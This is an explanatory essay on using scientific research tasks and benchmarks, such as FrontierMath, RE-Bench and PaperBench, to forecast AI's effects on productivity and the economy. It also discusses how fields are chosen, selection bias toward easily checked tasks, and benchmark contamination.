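# Scientific research tasks as a test of AI capabilities and of AI's effects on the wider economy

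## Why research tasks are used to judge AI's economic effects

Scientific research and development, or R&D, is organised work to produce new knowledge, methods or products, including the software engineering and mathematics that people do for research. Forecasters and economists often draw conclusions about the whole economy from how well AI does this work, such as writing analysis code or proving a lemma. One reason is that an AI system that is good at research may well be good at other jobs too. The other is that faster research brings new technology sooner, which is one of the ways economies grow.

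Forecasters look at research tasks partly because economic statistics are still a poor guide to AI's effects. AI test scores keep rising, and forecasters want to know what the economy will look like if that continues. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) describe models that improve steadily on both cost and capability, but acknowledge that it is hard to translate those measurements into real-world productivity. They judge the effect on aggregate productivity to be small so far, and think the recent pickup in US productivity probably reflects causes older than generative AI. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) sees possible signs of a productivity gain, but calls them "debatable and not large". He finds that building data centres, together with the related stock market boom, has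 raised US GDP by about 0.6 per cent, but this increase comes from spending prompted by AI and would occur even if the models did no useful work.

AI's effect on the economy is hard to see in official figures. Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, rose 2.4 per cent in US businesses outside farming in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The average since 1947 is 2.2 per cent a year. A month earlier, the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* had put the same figure slightly below that average. The revision was larger than the gap between the new figure and the average. Nobody can identify AI's effect from such a figure, so forecasters look for something that changes earlier.

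### Epoch AI's version of the approach

The clearest statement of the approach is *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Google DeepMind commissioned the report and has a stake in the subject because it builds AI for science, but Epoch AI states that the conclusions are its own.

The computing power used to train leading AI models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI argued that this growth could continue until 2030. It then asked what the resulting systems would be able to do and how they would affect the world. It called this "an incredibly broad question" and narrowed it to the automation of scientific R&D in four fields: software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction.

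In these fields it combined benchmark scores, evidence of how people already use AI at work, and the opinions of specialists. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems and follow them over time. It extended trends only for benchmarks on which AI had already begun to improve, since a score stuck at the level of random guessing has no trend to extend. The result is a list of tasks that AI should, at a minimum, be able to do by 2030.

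Why research, out of everything people do for a living? Epoch AI gives several reasons, and they are of different kinds.

AI developers say they are aiming at science, as they did in 2025. OpenAI's *Our new blog for science*, from November 2026, calls faster scientific discovery one of the most effective ways for the company to pursue its mission. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) presents 20 partners in a programme that gives researchers free use of the company's models. OpenAI also wants to automate AI research. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company now has an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

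Such statements are decent evidence of where money and effort will go, and so of where effects may appear early. They are also a reason to doubt that research is a fair sample of work in general. If developers train their systems hard on research tasks, scores on those tasks may rise well before AI gets any good at jobs that no developer is targeting.

Epoch AI's next reason is that research is valuable because it raises productivity in other parts of the economy. Epoch AI adds a practical reason in a note to *What will AI look like in 2030?*, the short article that accompanied the full study, which is that R&D tasks are more likely than other work to have benchmarks. This is a good reason to start with research, but a task that is easy to measure can still matter very little.

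The last reason is that researchers should adopt AI fairly quickly. Epoch AI cited a survey in which academics had already done so. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) gives the company's own count of ChatGPT use for advanced science and mathematics. Weekly messages on these topics rose from 5.7 million to nearly 8.4 million over 2025, and about 1.3 million people a week were discussing them by January 2026. That is less than 0.2% of the 700 million weekly ChatGPT users that Epoch AI (2025) reported for August 2025, but a small share is expected because scientists are a small part of the population. The count does not show which messages led to scientific findings.

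Epoch AI also concedes that R&D will not necessarily be the first kind of work that AI automates, or the one that matters most economically. It grants that there are "credible arguments" that developers have more to gain from automating many ordinary tasks across the economy, and that these tasks are easier to automate. As an example, it notes that most of the programming AI now automates, by volume, is for commercial and hobby software unrelated to R&D.

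### Proxy and channel

The short article calls R&D tasks a "useful testbed" for examining what AI can do. The full study makes a different inference, giving weight to R&D because of its effect on productivity elsewhere.

One reason is that people expect performance on research tasks to indicate how well AI can do other work. For example, SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI systems can fix real faults in published software, using automatic tests to check the fixes. An economist who sees high scores might infer that the same system could repair a hotel chain's booking software, even though that isn't research. This inference is about what the system may be able to do now.

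In the second, AI affects the economy by speeding up research, which yields technology that raises output. Epoch AI quotes the malaria researcher Matthew Higgins, whose group had struggled for years to work out the details of a structure. The group then combined its own model with a prediction from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and could suddenly see how the whole structure worked. If work like this leads to a treatment, people will be healthier and some will work more, whether or not AlphaFold can do any other job.

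Either inference can hold without the other.

Mathematics is the clearest example of a field where AI's research results may indicate its ability in other jobs but will have hardly any direct effect on the economy, at least for some years. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, from October 2026, announced AI results on several famous problems. One was the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a region can be if a needle is to point in every direction inside it. Thirteen months earlier, Epoch AI had cited proving a substantive new theorem unaided as an example of a task on which AI showed little progress, so AI's mathematical ability has grown a great deal. If the ability to sustain a long, exact argument carries over to tax law or circuit design, the Kakeya result is evidence of what AI can do in those jobs. But no firm will produce more next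 year because of that result, and Epoch AI expects new mathematics to take years to reach even applied research.

Weather prediction shows that AI can be economically valuable at one research task without being able to do other kinds of work. According to the evidence that Epoch AI reviews, AI methods can beat the best conventional forecasts by 10 to 30 per cent on key variables such as temperature, wind and rainfall. One of these systems, GenCast, took five days to train on 32 chips and produces a forecast in eight minutes on a single chip, while the leading conventional methods take hours on a supercomputer. Better forecasts are financially valuable to power companies, farmers and emergency services. One estimate puts the savings from improved hurricane forecasts in the United States at 70 billion dollars between 2007 and 2020, before GenCast existed. But GenCast can't even draft a letter,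 so its success is not a sign that AI is about to do accountants' work.

Both inferences may well hold in software engineering, because programmers do much the same work in research and in business, and research in nearly every field needs code. Generalising from software engineering, though tempting, would be misleading for fields where only one of the inferences holds.

A forecast can treat research scores as a proxy for AI's performance in other work, or it can expect faster research to raise growth, and different evidence would count against each inference. Research scores are a poor proxy if they are high and AI still does badly in offices. If laboratories publish twice as much and no new products follow, then faster research is not raising growth as expected. Anyone who argues that growth will surge because AI has proved a famous conjecture therefore needs to choose which inference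 they are making.

### Measuring productivity and automation

Labour productivity can rise for several reasons, and a forecast has to specify which of them it covers. If a bakery with ten staff buys a second oven and the same people bake more bread, the cause is capital deepening, which is growth in the equipment, buildings and software available per worker. If the bakery instead finds a better way to schedule its ovens, and bakes more bread with the same staff and equipment, total factor productivity has risen. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain.

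The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) does this sum for the United States. Statisticians divide an index of output by an index of labour and capital combined. In 2025 output in private business outside farming grew 2.6 per cent and the combined inputs grew 1.7 per cent, which leaves 0.8 per cent for total factor productivity after rounding. They also split the growth of labour productivity into parts:

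| Source of US labour productivity growth, 2025 | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Capital deepening (the bureau's term is capital intensity) | 0.9 |
| Changes in the make-up of the workforce, such as education and age | 0.4 |
| Total factor productivity | 0.8 |
| Total (the parts do not add exactly, because of rounding) | 2.2 |

Research affects the economy through capital as well as through total factor productivity. When a hospital buys a scanner, the purchase is capital deepening, but someone had to invent the scanner first. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also counts R&D as a form of capital. In 2024, R&D contributed 0.7 percentage points of the 2.7 per cent growth in capital input. A forecaster who looks for the effects of AI-assisted research only in total factor productivity could therefore miss some of them.

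Total factor productivity roughly measures the remaining benefits of research, the spillovers. These go to people or firms other than those who paid for the research, as when a rival copies a design or an engineer uses a theorem from a journal. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the returns to society from scientific R&D are about twice the private returns, but warns that the data behind it are scarce.

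The automation share is the fraction of the tasks in a line of work that machines perform. To calculate it, economists need a list of those tasks. For the United States, they usually use O*NET, the Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks and activities. They can also use O*NET to measure how much the activities in a research job overlap with those in another field, such as insurance. This overlap matters a good deal to anyone who treats research as a proxy for other kinds of work.

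### From a test score to a growth figure

A growth forecast that starts from a benchmark score depends on about five steps, all of which have to hold. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of each step, and treats the steps as independent, should be about 33 per cent sure that they all hold. The first two steps are the same for the proxy and the channel.

1. From the score to the real task. The benchmark has to resemble the work it stands in for, and the system must not have picked up the answers in training. SWE-bench Verified includes only faults that an automatic test can check, and nearly all of them involve changes to one or two files. Plenty of programming is messier than that.
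2. From ability now to ability at the date of the forecast. The past trend has to continue. In Epoch AI's version this means that developers keep adding computing power and that models keep getting better as they do.

A forecaster who uses research as a proxy then has three more steps to defend.

3. From research tasks to other jobs. Systems that do better at research have to do better at the other work too, including work that developers have not trained them for.
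4. From ability to adoption, meaning actual use of AI at work. The system has to be reliable enough, cheap enough and not too awkward to fit into the way people already do the job.
5. From adoption to output. The tasks that AI speeds up have to be a large enough share of the total, and the remaining tasks must not hold everything back.

Epoch AI quantifies the fifth step. It starts from an estimate that people could do about 34 per cent of US work tasks remotely, and assumes these are the tasks AI can affect. If AI doubled output in half of them, or 17 per cent of all tasks, simply adding up the gains would make the economy 17 per cent bigger. Epoch AI instead estimates 6 to 10 per cent, because tasks depend on each other. A software company that doubles its programming output but leaves its sales team unchanged will not double its revenue, because selling becomes a bottleneck, the slow task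 that limits the whole.

For the channel, the last three steps are different.

3. From faster tasks to faster research. AI has to speed up the tasks that are holding projects up. Quicker data analysis is little help to a biologist who is waiting for cells to grow.
4. From research to technology in use. Somebody has to turn the finding into a product, get it past any regulator and persuade people to buy it.
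5. From technology to growth. The product has to raise output by enough, in enough firms, to register in a national figure, and much of that depends on spillovers.

Neither route shows when the economic effects would arrive. Epoch AI says its economic model has no timeline, and it uses history to estimate one. Online sales took about a decade to reach the amount that companies had invested in information technology in 1999, and Epoch AI treats "decades" as a pessimistic limit for broad automation. Effects that come through research can take longer. In medicine, one study that Epoch AI cites found a median of 28 years between the start of research on a new drug target and the first clinical trials, and trials and approval typically take another eight years. AI might greatly shorten the first period, but the second depends mostly on how long trials take and what regulators will accept.

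## Choosing which fields to track

A forecaster who uses research tasks in this way first has to choose which fields to follow, since nobody can follow all of them. The choice shapes the forecast because AI looks much more advanced to someone who follows programming than to someone who follows dentistry.

Forecasters mostly choose fields by whether they have benchmarks, how much they are worth, and how quickly the people in them adopt AI. Each criterion is sensible but can mislead. The criteria also lead to different choices, as a comparison of software engineering, mathematics, drug development and management shows most clearly. Management is included, though it isn't a research field, because forecasters who treat research as a proxy hope to learn something about jobs like it.

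### Benchmark availability

Without a benchmark, a forecaster must rely mostly on experts' opinions. Epoch AI also argues that imperfect benchmarks still reflect real progress, and that researchers design new ones to address the gaps the old ones exposed.

Researchers have made benchmarks where it was convenient to do so. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) measured how far this skews the benchmarks' coverage of real-world work. It compared 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser, with the work of 1,016 US occupations.

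The researchers arranged the contents of O*NET in two trees. One divides work by domain, from 23 job families down to occupations and single tasks. The other divides it by skill, from four broad categories such as "interacting with others" down to 41 activities. GPT-5 read the benchmark tasks and listed every branch each one belonged to. For large, repetitive benchmarks, the researchers drew tasks five at a time and stopped when further tasks added almost no new branches, which left 10,288 tasks to map. A second model labelled the tasks in each occupation as digital or physical. The researchers could then compare the number of benchmark examples in each job family with the number of people who work in it and what they earn.

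Computing and mathematics had by far the most examples, mainly programming tasks, though Wang and colleagues put the field at only 7.6 per cent of US employment. Anthropic (2026), in the June edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use its Claude models, gives 4 per cent. Both figures draw on the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the lower one would make the mismatch worse. Other fields do most of their work on computers and still get very little attention:

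| Job family | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

GPT-5, the language model used to sort the tasks, found a valid place for 91.2 per cent of the examples in the domain tree and 95.5 per cent in the skill tree. Wang and colleagues report that two people checked 90 random examples, with agreement of 90.9 per cent on domains and 89.3 per cent on skills. Their appendix describes a different check, in which three graduate students graded 20 examples from each benchmark and agreed with the model 92 and 93 per cent of the time. It isn't clear how the two checks relate. Many of the disagreements came from vague tasks such as "Build a music recommendation system", which could belong to media or to computing.

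An error rate of roughly one in ten can't explain why computing dominates. It could distort the very small shares if the model tended to put management tasks in other categories, and an overall agreement rate would not reveal that.

Wang and colleagues think that researchers choose tasks for convenience, favouring those whose instructions are easy to write and whose results are easy to verify. This is plausible, because a researcher can test a repaired program in seconds, but it might take years to find out whether a manager was right to close a branch office, and even then nobody would know what would have happened if it had stayed open.

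The study covers only agent benchmarks, so it leaves out question-and-answer tests, including most of those in mathematics. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many neglected fields have good tests of small, single steps. The shortage in law, for example, is of tests that resemble a lawyer's whole job.

Hudson (2026) found similar gaps in a wider survey, *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*. To help banks choose between models, Hudson sorted 452 public benchmarks into O*NET's 41 general work activities. Only 24 of the activities had any benchmarks. The other 17 were physical or managerial, such as operating vehicles, coaching, negotiating and staffing.

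Even 24 may be too high. Hudson counts MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, as evidence about "judging the qualities of objects, services, or people", although answering exam questions is quite different from interviewing a job applicant. Wang and colleagues, however, found at least some coverage for 85.4 per cent of their skill tree, or about 35 activities out of 41. They counted every skill that a single task involved and included two robotics benchmarks, whereas Hudson assigned each benchmark as a whole, according to what it mainly measures. The share of human work that benchmarks "cover" therefore depends heavily on the counting rule.

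### Economic value

The second criterion is to track the fields that are worth the most, since a given improvement matters more in a large field than in a small one. But "worth" can mean at least three things.

Fields can be ranked by total wages, or the wage bill, which is the number of workers multiplied by their average pay. Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj (2026) used the wage bill to decide how many questions each group of occupations should get in *ORQA*, a test of occupational knowledge. Fields can also be ranked by wages per worker, which can give a very different order. Suppose a country has three million clerks earning $45,000 each and 10,000 surgeons earning $400,000 each. The surgeons rank first on wages per worker, but their wage bill is $4 billion and the clerks' is $135 billion. If AI saved a tenth of everyone's time, the clerks would account for nearly all of the value of the time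 saved.

Total wages are therefore the better guide to the effect on the whole economy. Wages per worker matter for the narrower question of whether an expensive AI system is worth running for an hour to save an hour of somebody's time.

The third meaning is what an AI developer can charge for. Developers usually bill business customers by the token, a small piece of text that a model processes, so Anthropic's figures on token use offer some indirect evidence. They suggest that pay is a loose guide to how much AI a customer will buy. Marketing managers earn about twice as much an hour as editors ($80 against $37), and conversations about their tasks use about 2.5 times as many tokens. But pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, and conversations about pharmacists' tasks use only a twentieth as many tokens.

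Competition also limits what developers can charge. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) lists as an open question whether the leading developers can capture enough value to pay for their data centres. If they can't, customers will keep more of the benefit, and AI may be worth a great deal in fields that earn developers little. Likely revenue helps predict where developers will direct their efforts, but the wage bill is a better guide to how the economy will change if they succeed.

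None of the three works well for research as a channel. Researchers' wages measure what society spends on research and leave out the spillovers. In drug development, Epoch AI notes, companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on R&D, and the world spends trillions on medicines. About half of the R&D money goes on clinical trials, which have three phases. About half of the drugs fail at each phase, so roughly one in eight gets through all three. If better-designed drugs passed each phase 60 per cent of the time instead of 50, more than one in five would get through, and the number of successful drugs would rise by over 70 per cent without any change in the number of researchers or their pay.

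### Speed of adoption

Adoption is an attractive criterion because it shows that someone finds AI useful outside a test. It also reflects obstacles that a benchmark leaves out, such as a manager's opposition to using AI.

The main source for the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks firms every two weeks whether they use AI. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 per cent of firms did so from December 2025 to early May 2026. TechInformed, summarising a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, puts the share at just over 21 per cent for the second quarter.

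AI use varies a great deal by industry. Your AI Reference (2026), which summarises the Census review, reports rates of 39.7 per cent in the information industry and 33.9 per cent in finance and insurance, against 19.8 per cent nationally. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* uses a Census supplement from the preceding winter and shows information, professional services, education and finance well ahead nationally, with agriculture, transport and construction behind.

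In these figures, a firm in which one person uses a chatbot to write advertisements counts the same as a firm that has handed most of its programming to agents. Large firms are more likely to use AI, so the share is higher when firms are weighted by employment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, gives 18 per cent of firms for the winter of 2025–26, but 32 per cent with that weighting.

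The survey's question also changed in November 2025. The Census Bureau used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services", and now asks about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). The Economic Innovation Group compared the answers and found that the gap could be quite large and varied by industry. A series that joins the old and new figures will therefore show a jump that comes partly from the new wording.

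Industry figures also can't show how fast people adopt AI for management, because every industry has managers. A forecaster needs data on tasks, such as the data in the Anthropic Economic Index. Computing and mathematics make up roughly 30 per cent of Claude use. Management makes up 4 per cent of sessions, though managers are 7 per cent of US workers. Managers were 23 per cent of the people who answered Anthropic's survey, but they seem to use Claude mostly for things other than managing. Many of those surveyed named judgement and management as abilities that AI lacks.

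Management's share of Claude use has changed little while the models have improved greatly. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that it fell from 5 to 3 per cent between the start of 2025 and that August, while science rose from 6 to over 7 per cent. Total use was growing, so the amount of management work that people do with Claude may still have increased. Scientists' use leans towards data analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

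The mix of tasks also depends on the product. The Decoder reports that in February 2026 coding was 35 per cent of use on Claude.ai, the chat service, and the ten most common tasks made up 19 per cent, down from 24 per cent three months earlier. PPC Land adds that since August 2025 the share of computing and mathematical tasks had fallen by 18 per cent on Claude.ai and risen by 14 per cent in the API, the service through which other software calls the model. According to Anthropic (2026), programmers were moving their work to more automated tools, which someone who watched only the chat service might have mistaken for a loss of interest. These figures cover only one company's customers, who may differ from those of other companies.

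Choosing fields by adoption alone also creates a more general problem. In *Position*, a paper on forecasting AI's effects on work, Yong Suk Lee (2026) points out that firms use AI where they expect the highest returns and face the fewest constraints. Early adopters are the easy cases, so their results will tend to overstate how well AI will do elsewhere.

### Epoch AI's table of obstacles

In 2025 Epoch AI tried to predict adoption by rating four obstacles in each of its research fields. It split molecular biology into two kinds of work. A tick means the obstacle is manageable, and a cross means it could prevent adoption. A double mark shows more confidence.

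| Field | Reliability | Fitting into the workflow | Cost | Specialist data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | ✓✓ | ✓✓ | ✓✓ | ✓✓ |
| Mathematics | ✓ | ? | ✓✓ | ✓ |
| Biology: predicting molecules | ✘✘ | ✓✓ | ✓✓ | ✘✘ |
| Biology: desk research | ✘ | ✓ | ✓✓ | ✓ |
| Weather prediction | ? | ✓✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

Reliability here depends on how easily a user can catch a mistake and how much harm the mistake does. Software does well because checking code takes little time compared with writing it. Predicted molecules do badly because checking them requires laboratory work. Weather gets a question mark because forecasts are easy to score against the next day's weather, but a farmer has to act before then.

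Epoch AI was least worried about cost, because it found that the price of a given level of AI ability had been falling at least tenfold a year. It also checked whether there would be enough chips. The world has about three billion workers, who spend about a third of their time working, and about a quarter of their tasks are suitable for remote work. Giving each remote worker the equivalent of one H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, would therefore take about 250 million chips at any one time. Epoch AI expected the equivalent of 600 million H100s by 2030, with at least half of them free to run models rather than train them.

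The mathematics row is the most clearly out of date. Epoch AI doubted that AI would fit mathematicians' workflow because AI had had little real success in mathematics, and because mathematicians might have to write far more of their proofs in a form that a computer can check. The results that OpenAI announced in October 2026 have removed the first reason. They also weaken the worry that some specialities have too few papers for AI to learn from. The question mark should probably now be a tick, although mathematicians still have to find a way to keep up with the many new results.

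The ratings for software engineering still look about right, but one of the reasons for them is now weaker. Checking everything that a team of agents produces takes a long time, even if a single piece of AI-written code may be quick to check. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August agents there were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Anthropic is an extreme case and is reporting on itself, but Epoch AI had warned that software agents would run into this problem if engineers still had to step in.

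The double tick for software workflow also needs a qualification. Giving programmers AI tools is easy, and companies have done so on a large scale, but the bigger gains seem to need more upheaval. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces.

The crosses in biology are more likely to last because they reflect the time and money that experiments take. A better model removes that obstacle only to the extent that it makes experiments unnecessary.

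### How the criteria pull apart

Put side by side, the four fields look quite different on each criterion:

| Field | Benchmarks | Economic value | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Plentiful | High, and developers already charge for it | Fast |
| Mathematics | Plentiful where answers are checkable | Few jobs; benefits to other fields are large but slow | Few obstacles left |
| Drug development | Good for molecules, poor for later stages | Very high, mostly outside researchers' wages | Quick in early research, slow in trials |
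| Management | Very few | High total wages and high pay | Slow for management tasks themselves |

A forecaster who chose fields by benchmarks would track software and mathematics. Choosing by value would add drug development and management, and choosing by adoption would put software first. Only software ranks high on all three criteria, which is a good reason to track it but also to be wary of it.

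### The selection effect

Benchmark designers, AI developers and users all like tasks whose results can be checked quickly and with certainty. If a programming task has automatic tests, for example, a designer can score it without paying an expert. A developer can train a model on it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts the task many times and the training strengthens whatever passed. A user can run the same tests before trusting the result. A field full of such tasks will therefore tend to have many benchmarks, rapid progress and early adoption together. All three may result from the field being easy to check, so they may not be separate signs that AI is getting better at work in general.

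Suppose that over a year AI's success rate rises by 30 percentage points on tasks that are easy to check and by 10 points on the rest. If nine-tenths of benchmark tasks are easy to check, the average benchmark score rises by 28 points. If only three-tenths of tasks in the economy are easy to check, the average gain across the economy is 16 points. A forecaster who relied on the benchmark average would overstate progress by three-quarters, even if every benchmark were accurate.

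In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) had language models rate 17,951 O*NET tasks to estimate which work is easy to train AI on. Tasks that need a body, 43.9 per cent of the total, scored zero. The models rated each of the others from 1 to 10 on eight features, such as how certainly someone can verify the result and how cheaply a developer can simulate the setting. The researchers then converted each task's average to a scale from 0 to 100, so a task averaging 5.5 would score 50.

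Computing and mathematics scored highest of the 22 occupational groups, at 56.1, and construction scored lowest, at 7.6. Computing and mathematics also has the most agent benchmarks and makes up a large part of Claude use. Chief executives and microbiologists scored low, although earlier measures had rated both as highly exposed to AI. Two other language models produced almost the same ranking of occupations (correlations of about 0.97), but all the models could be wrong about what developers will manage to train.

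The scores also don't divide neatly between research and ordinary work. Office and administrative jobs scored 53.2, close behind computing, and data entry had the highest single score. Progress in software may well carry over to payroll clerks, whose work is also easy to check, and be a much weaker guide to progress in microbiology, even though microbiologists are researchers.

Some evidence also links training to adoption. In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) collected about 888,000 sets of instructions that people had written for AI agents and published on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They measured how closely these matched the tasks in 748 occupations, as a sign of what people hand over to AI rather than just ask it about. The match had a correlation of 0.56 with Tomei and Klein Teeselink's scores and only 0.26 with a measure of existing Claude use. So people seem to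 delegate the kinds of work that are easy to train AI on. The evidence is far from conclusive, since people who publish on GitHub are mostly technical, and roofers would score low on both delegation and ease of training whether or not one affects the other.

The size of the selection effect depends on how much training in one field improves a model in others. Epoch AI treats this as an open question. It notes that models have got better at puzzles from an undisclosed game, on which they probably had no training, but that it is less clear how well their skills carry over to work that is hard to verify. If skills carry over easily, the 10 points in the example should be closer to 30, and the bias largely disappears.

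The best reply to the whole complaint is that people in most fields use software, so an AI that can program can help with their work even if nobody has written a benchmark for it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. People also use coding tools for work that isn't coding. Anthropic found that the typical Claude Code session that produced a blog post or article needed a single human prompt, while the typical chat took 13 rounds. At Anthropic itself, according to Wilmers and colleagues, sales staff closed more sales and the company processed more contracts as agents spread.

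This is a strong argument for research as a channel, because faster programming should speed up any science held up by programming work. It is a weaker argument for research as a proxy, because an AI that can write a hospital's scheduling system has not shown that it can decide which ward to close or persuade the nurses to accept the decision. Forecasters have to track some of that kind of work directly, even if the tests are slower, more expensive and less precise.

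## Choosing research tasks and scoring them

A forecaster who has chosen a field still needs specific tasks to follow and a way to score them. News of AI's successes isn't enough. OpenAI's results on famous mathematical problems show that AI can solve some very hard ones, but not how many similar problems it failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Announcements also tend to omit what the attempts cost, how much mathematicians helped, and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Benchmarks avoid most of these shortcomings because their designers fix the tasks in advance, test every system under the same conditions, and report failures as well as successes.

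### Building a benchmark

Designers must choose between tasks that are typical of the field and tasks that are hard for current AI. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) wanted typical ones. They collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists, and asked for hard ones but kept those that AI could solve. Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 problems for their interest and difficulty from 652 unsolved problems on a website about the mathematician Paul Erdős. Typical tasks are a better guide to ordinary research, but hard tasks stay useful for longer because the best systems may soon solve nearly all the typical ones. A system that solves 3 per cent of a set of hard problems can't be said to do 3 per cent of mathematics.

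Even the typical tasks are not a random sample. Chandra and colleagues mostly invited physicists they knew, and some fields, such as quantum field theory, have many more calculations with checkable answers than others.

The designers then set the tools and the budget. A generous budget shows what AI can do at its best, while a tight one is closer to what most users will pay for. In October, for example, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems the same ten problems. GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI released in September, solved seven of them for $36 in total. ProofCouncil, software from an academic team that runs on the same model but uses far more computing, solved nine for $1,888. The two extra solutions cost about $926 each.

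Each task also needs a definition of success. A program can compare a final answer with the official one in seconds, but it can't assess the quality of the reasoning. Experts can, but they are slow and expensive. First Proof brought together thirty experts for two days to grade at most fifty solutions. They judged that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. Checking only the final answers would have missed the inadequate citations.

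Designers need a human baseline to interpret the scores. They can pay experts to do the tasks or ask them how long the tasks would take. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, took the first approach for RE-Bench, its 2024 test of AI research programming. Its 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each, a total of 568 hours of skilled work for seven tasks. Chandra and colleagues relied on an estimate that a world expert would need about a day or less for a typical problem. Estimates are much cheaper, but people are often wrong about how long a job will take.

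Finally, the designers have to keep the answers out of the data on which developers train their models. If a model has already seen an answer, a correct response shows only that it remembers. This problem is called contamination, and each remedy has a cost:

- Designers can keep the questions secret, but then outsiders can't look for mistakes in them.
- They can write new questions, but these go stale. An answer to one of the TheoPhysEval problems appeared in print soon after the tests, and future models may train on the rest, because the researchers published the whole set.
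- They can use unsolved problems, which have no known answer to leak, but most systems will then score zero.

Switching off web search does not stop models from drawing on published work. Chandra and colleagues ran every system with and without web search. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 problems with it and 46 without, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 both times. Many of the problems depend on formulas from particular papers, so the models had evidently memorised a good deal of the physics literature. Knowing the literature makes a physicist better at the job, and the same is true of an AI, so this memorisation is a flaw in the test only when the model remembers the answer itself.

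### Questions with one checkable answer

FrontierMath is the best-known benchmark of this type. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it has 338 original problems; a typical one takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The 43 most difficult form a separate set called Tier 4. Epoch AI has published only 12 of the 338.

The AI receives a problem, the type of answer required (often a whole number) and a tool for running Python code. It can use up to a million tokens, and if it reaches 660,000 it has to answer in its next message. It must submit a short Python function that returns the answer. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing one earns nothing. The reasoning isn't graded, so a good approach with an arithmetic slip earns nothing, while a bad argument that reaches the right answer still earns the point.

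The best systems have now saturated even the hardest part. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on Tier 4, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. That would be 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems, so its high score deserves some suspicion. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8 per cent in the same comparison without that access, so access might explain part of the ten-point gap between the two companies, but not why AI in general does so well.

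### Research code and replication

RE-Bench covers the programming that AI researchers do. In each task, the AI receives a starting program, a machine with powerful chips and, usually, a way to check its score while it works. It has to return something better, such as faster code or a model that makes fewer errors. METR scales the results so that the starting program scores 0 and a strong expert solution scores 1. Unlike FrontierMath's scoring, this scale measures degrees of success.

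The original results are out of date as a measure of AI, but they show how much a comparison with people depends on the time limit. With two hours per task, the best AI agents of 2024 scored about four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the AI.

Such tests are difficult to make realistic. Epoch AI points out that the most important AI research happens inside companies, where outsiders can't see it, and that experiments at a realistic scale need more chips than a benchmark designer can usually afford.

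PaperBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests replication. The AI receives a machine-learning paper and must write code from scratch that reproduces its main results, without looking at the original code. The designers divided the task for 20 papers into 8,316 separately graded parts, about 416 per paper. A part might require the code to implement a certain method, to run, or to produce results that match the published ones. A language model grades the parts because people would take far too long, and the score is a weighted average of those grades. The best system in the original tests scored 21 per cent.

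Partial credit gives a fuller picture of what the AI did, but it can make unfinished work look nearly finished. *PHYRD* (2026), a newer benchmark in which AI reproduces and extends physics papers, has published marks for each task. On 29 of the tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that came before GPT-6 Astra, earned 140 of 153 points (92 per cent) but got full marks on only 22 tasks (76 per cent). A researcher who wants a first draft to work from may care more about the share of points, but the share of tasks with full marks is more relevant to someone who wants to hand over the whole job.

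### Life-science work

Scores are lower in biology. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 60.3 per cent on LifeSciBench, hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 59.9 per cent, and 37.1 per cent on GeneBench Pro, up from 32.3 per cent. It improved far more on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of research workflows in several sciences, from 22.4 to 64.6 per cent.

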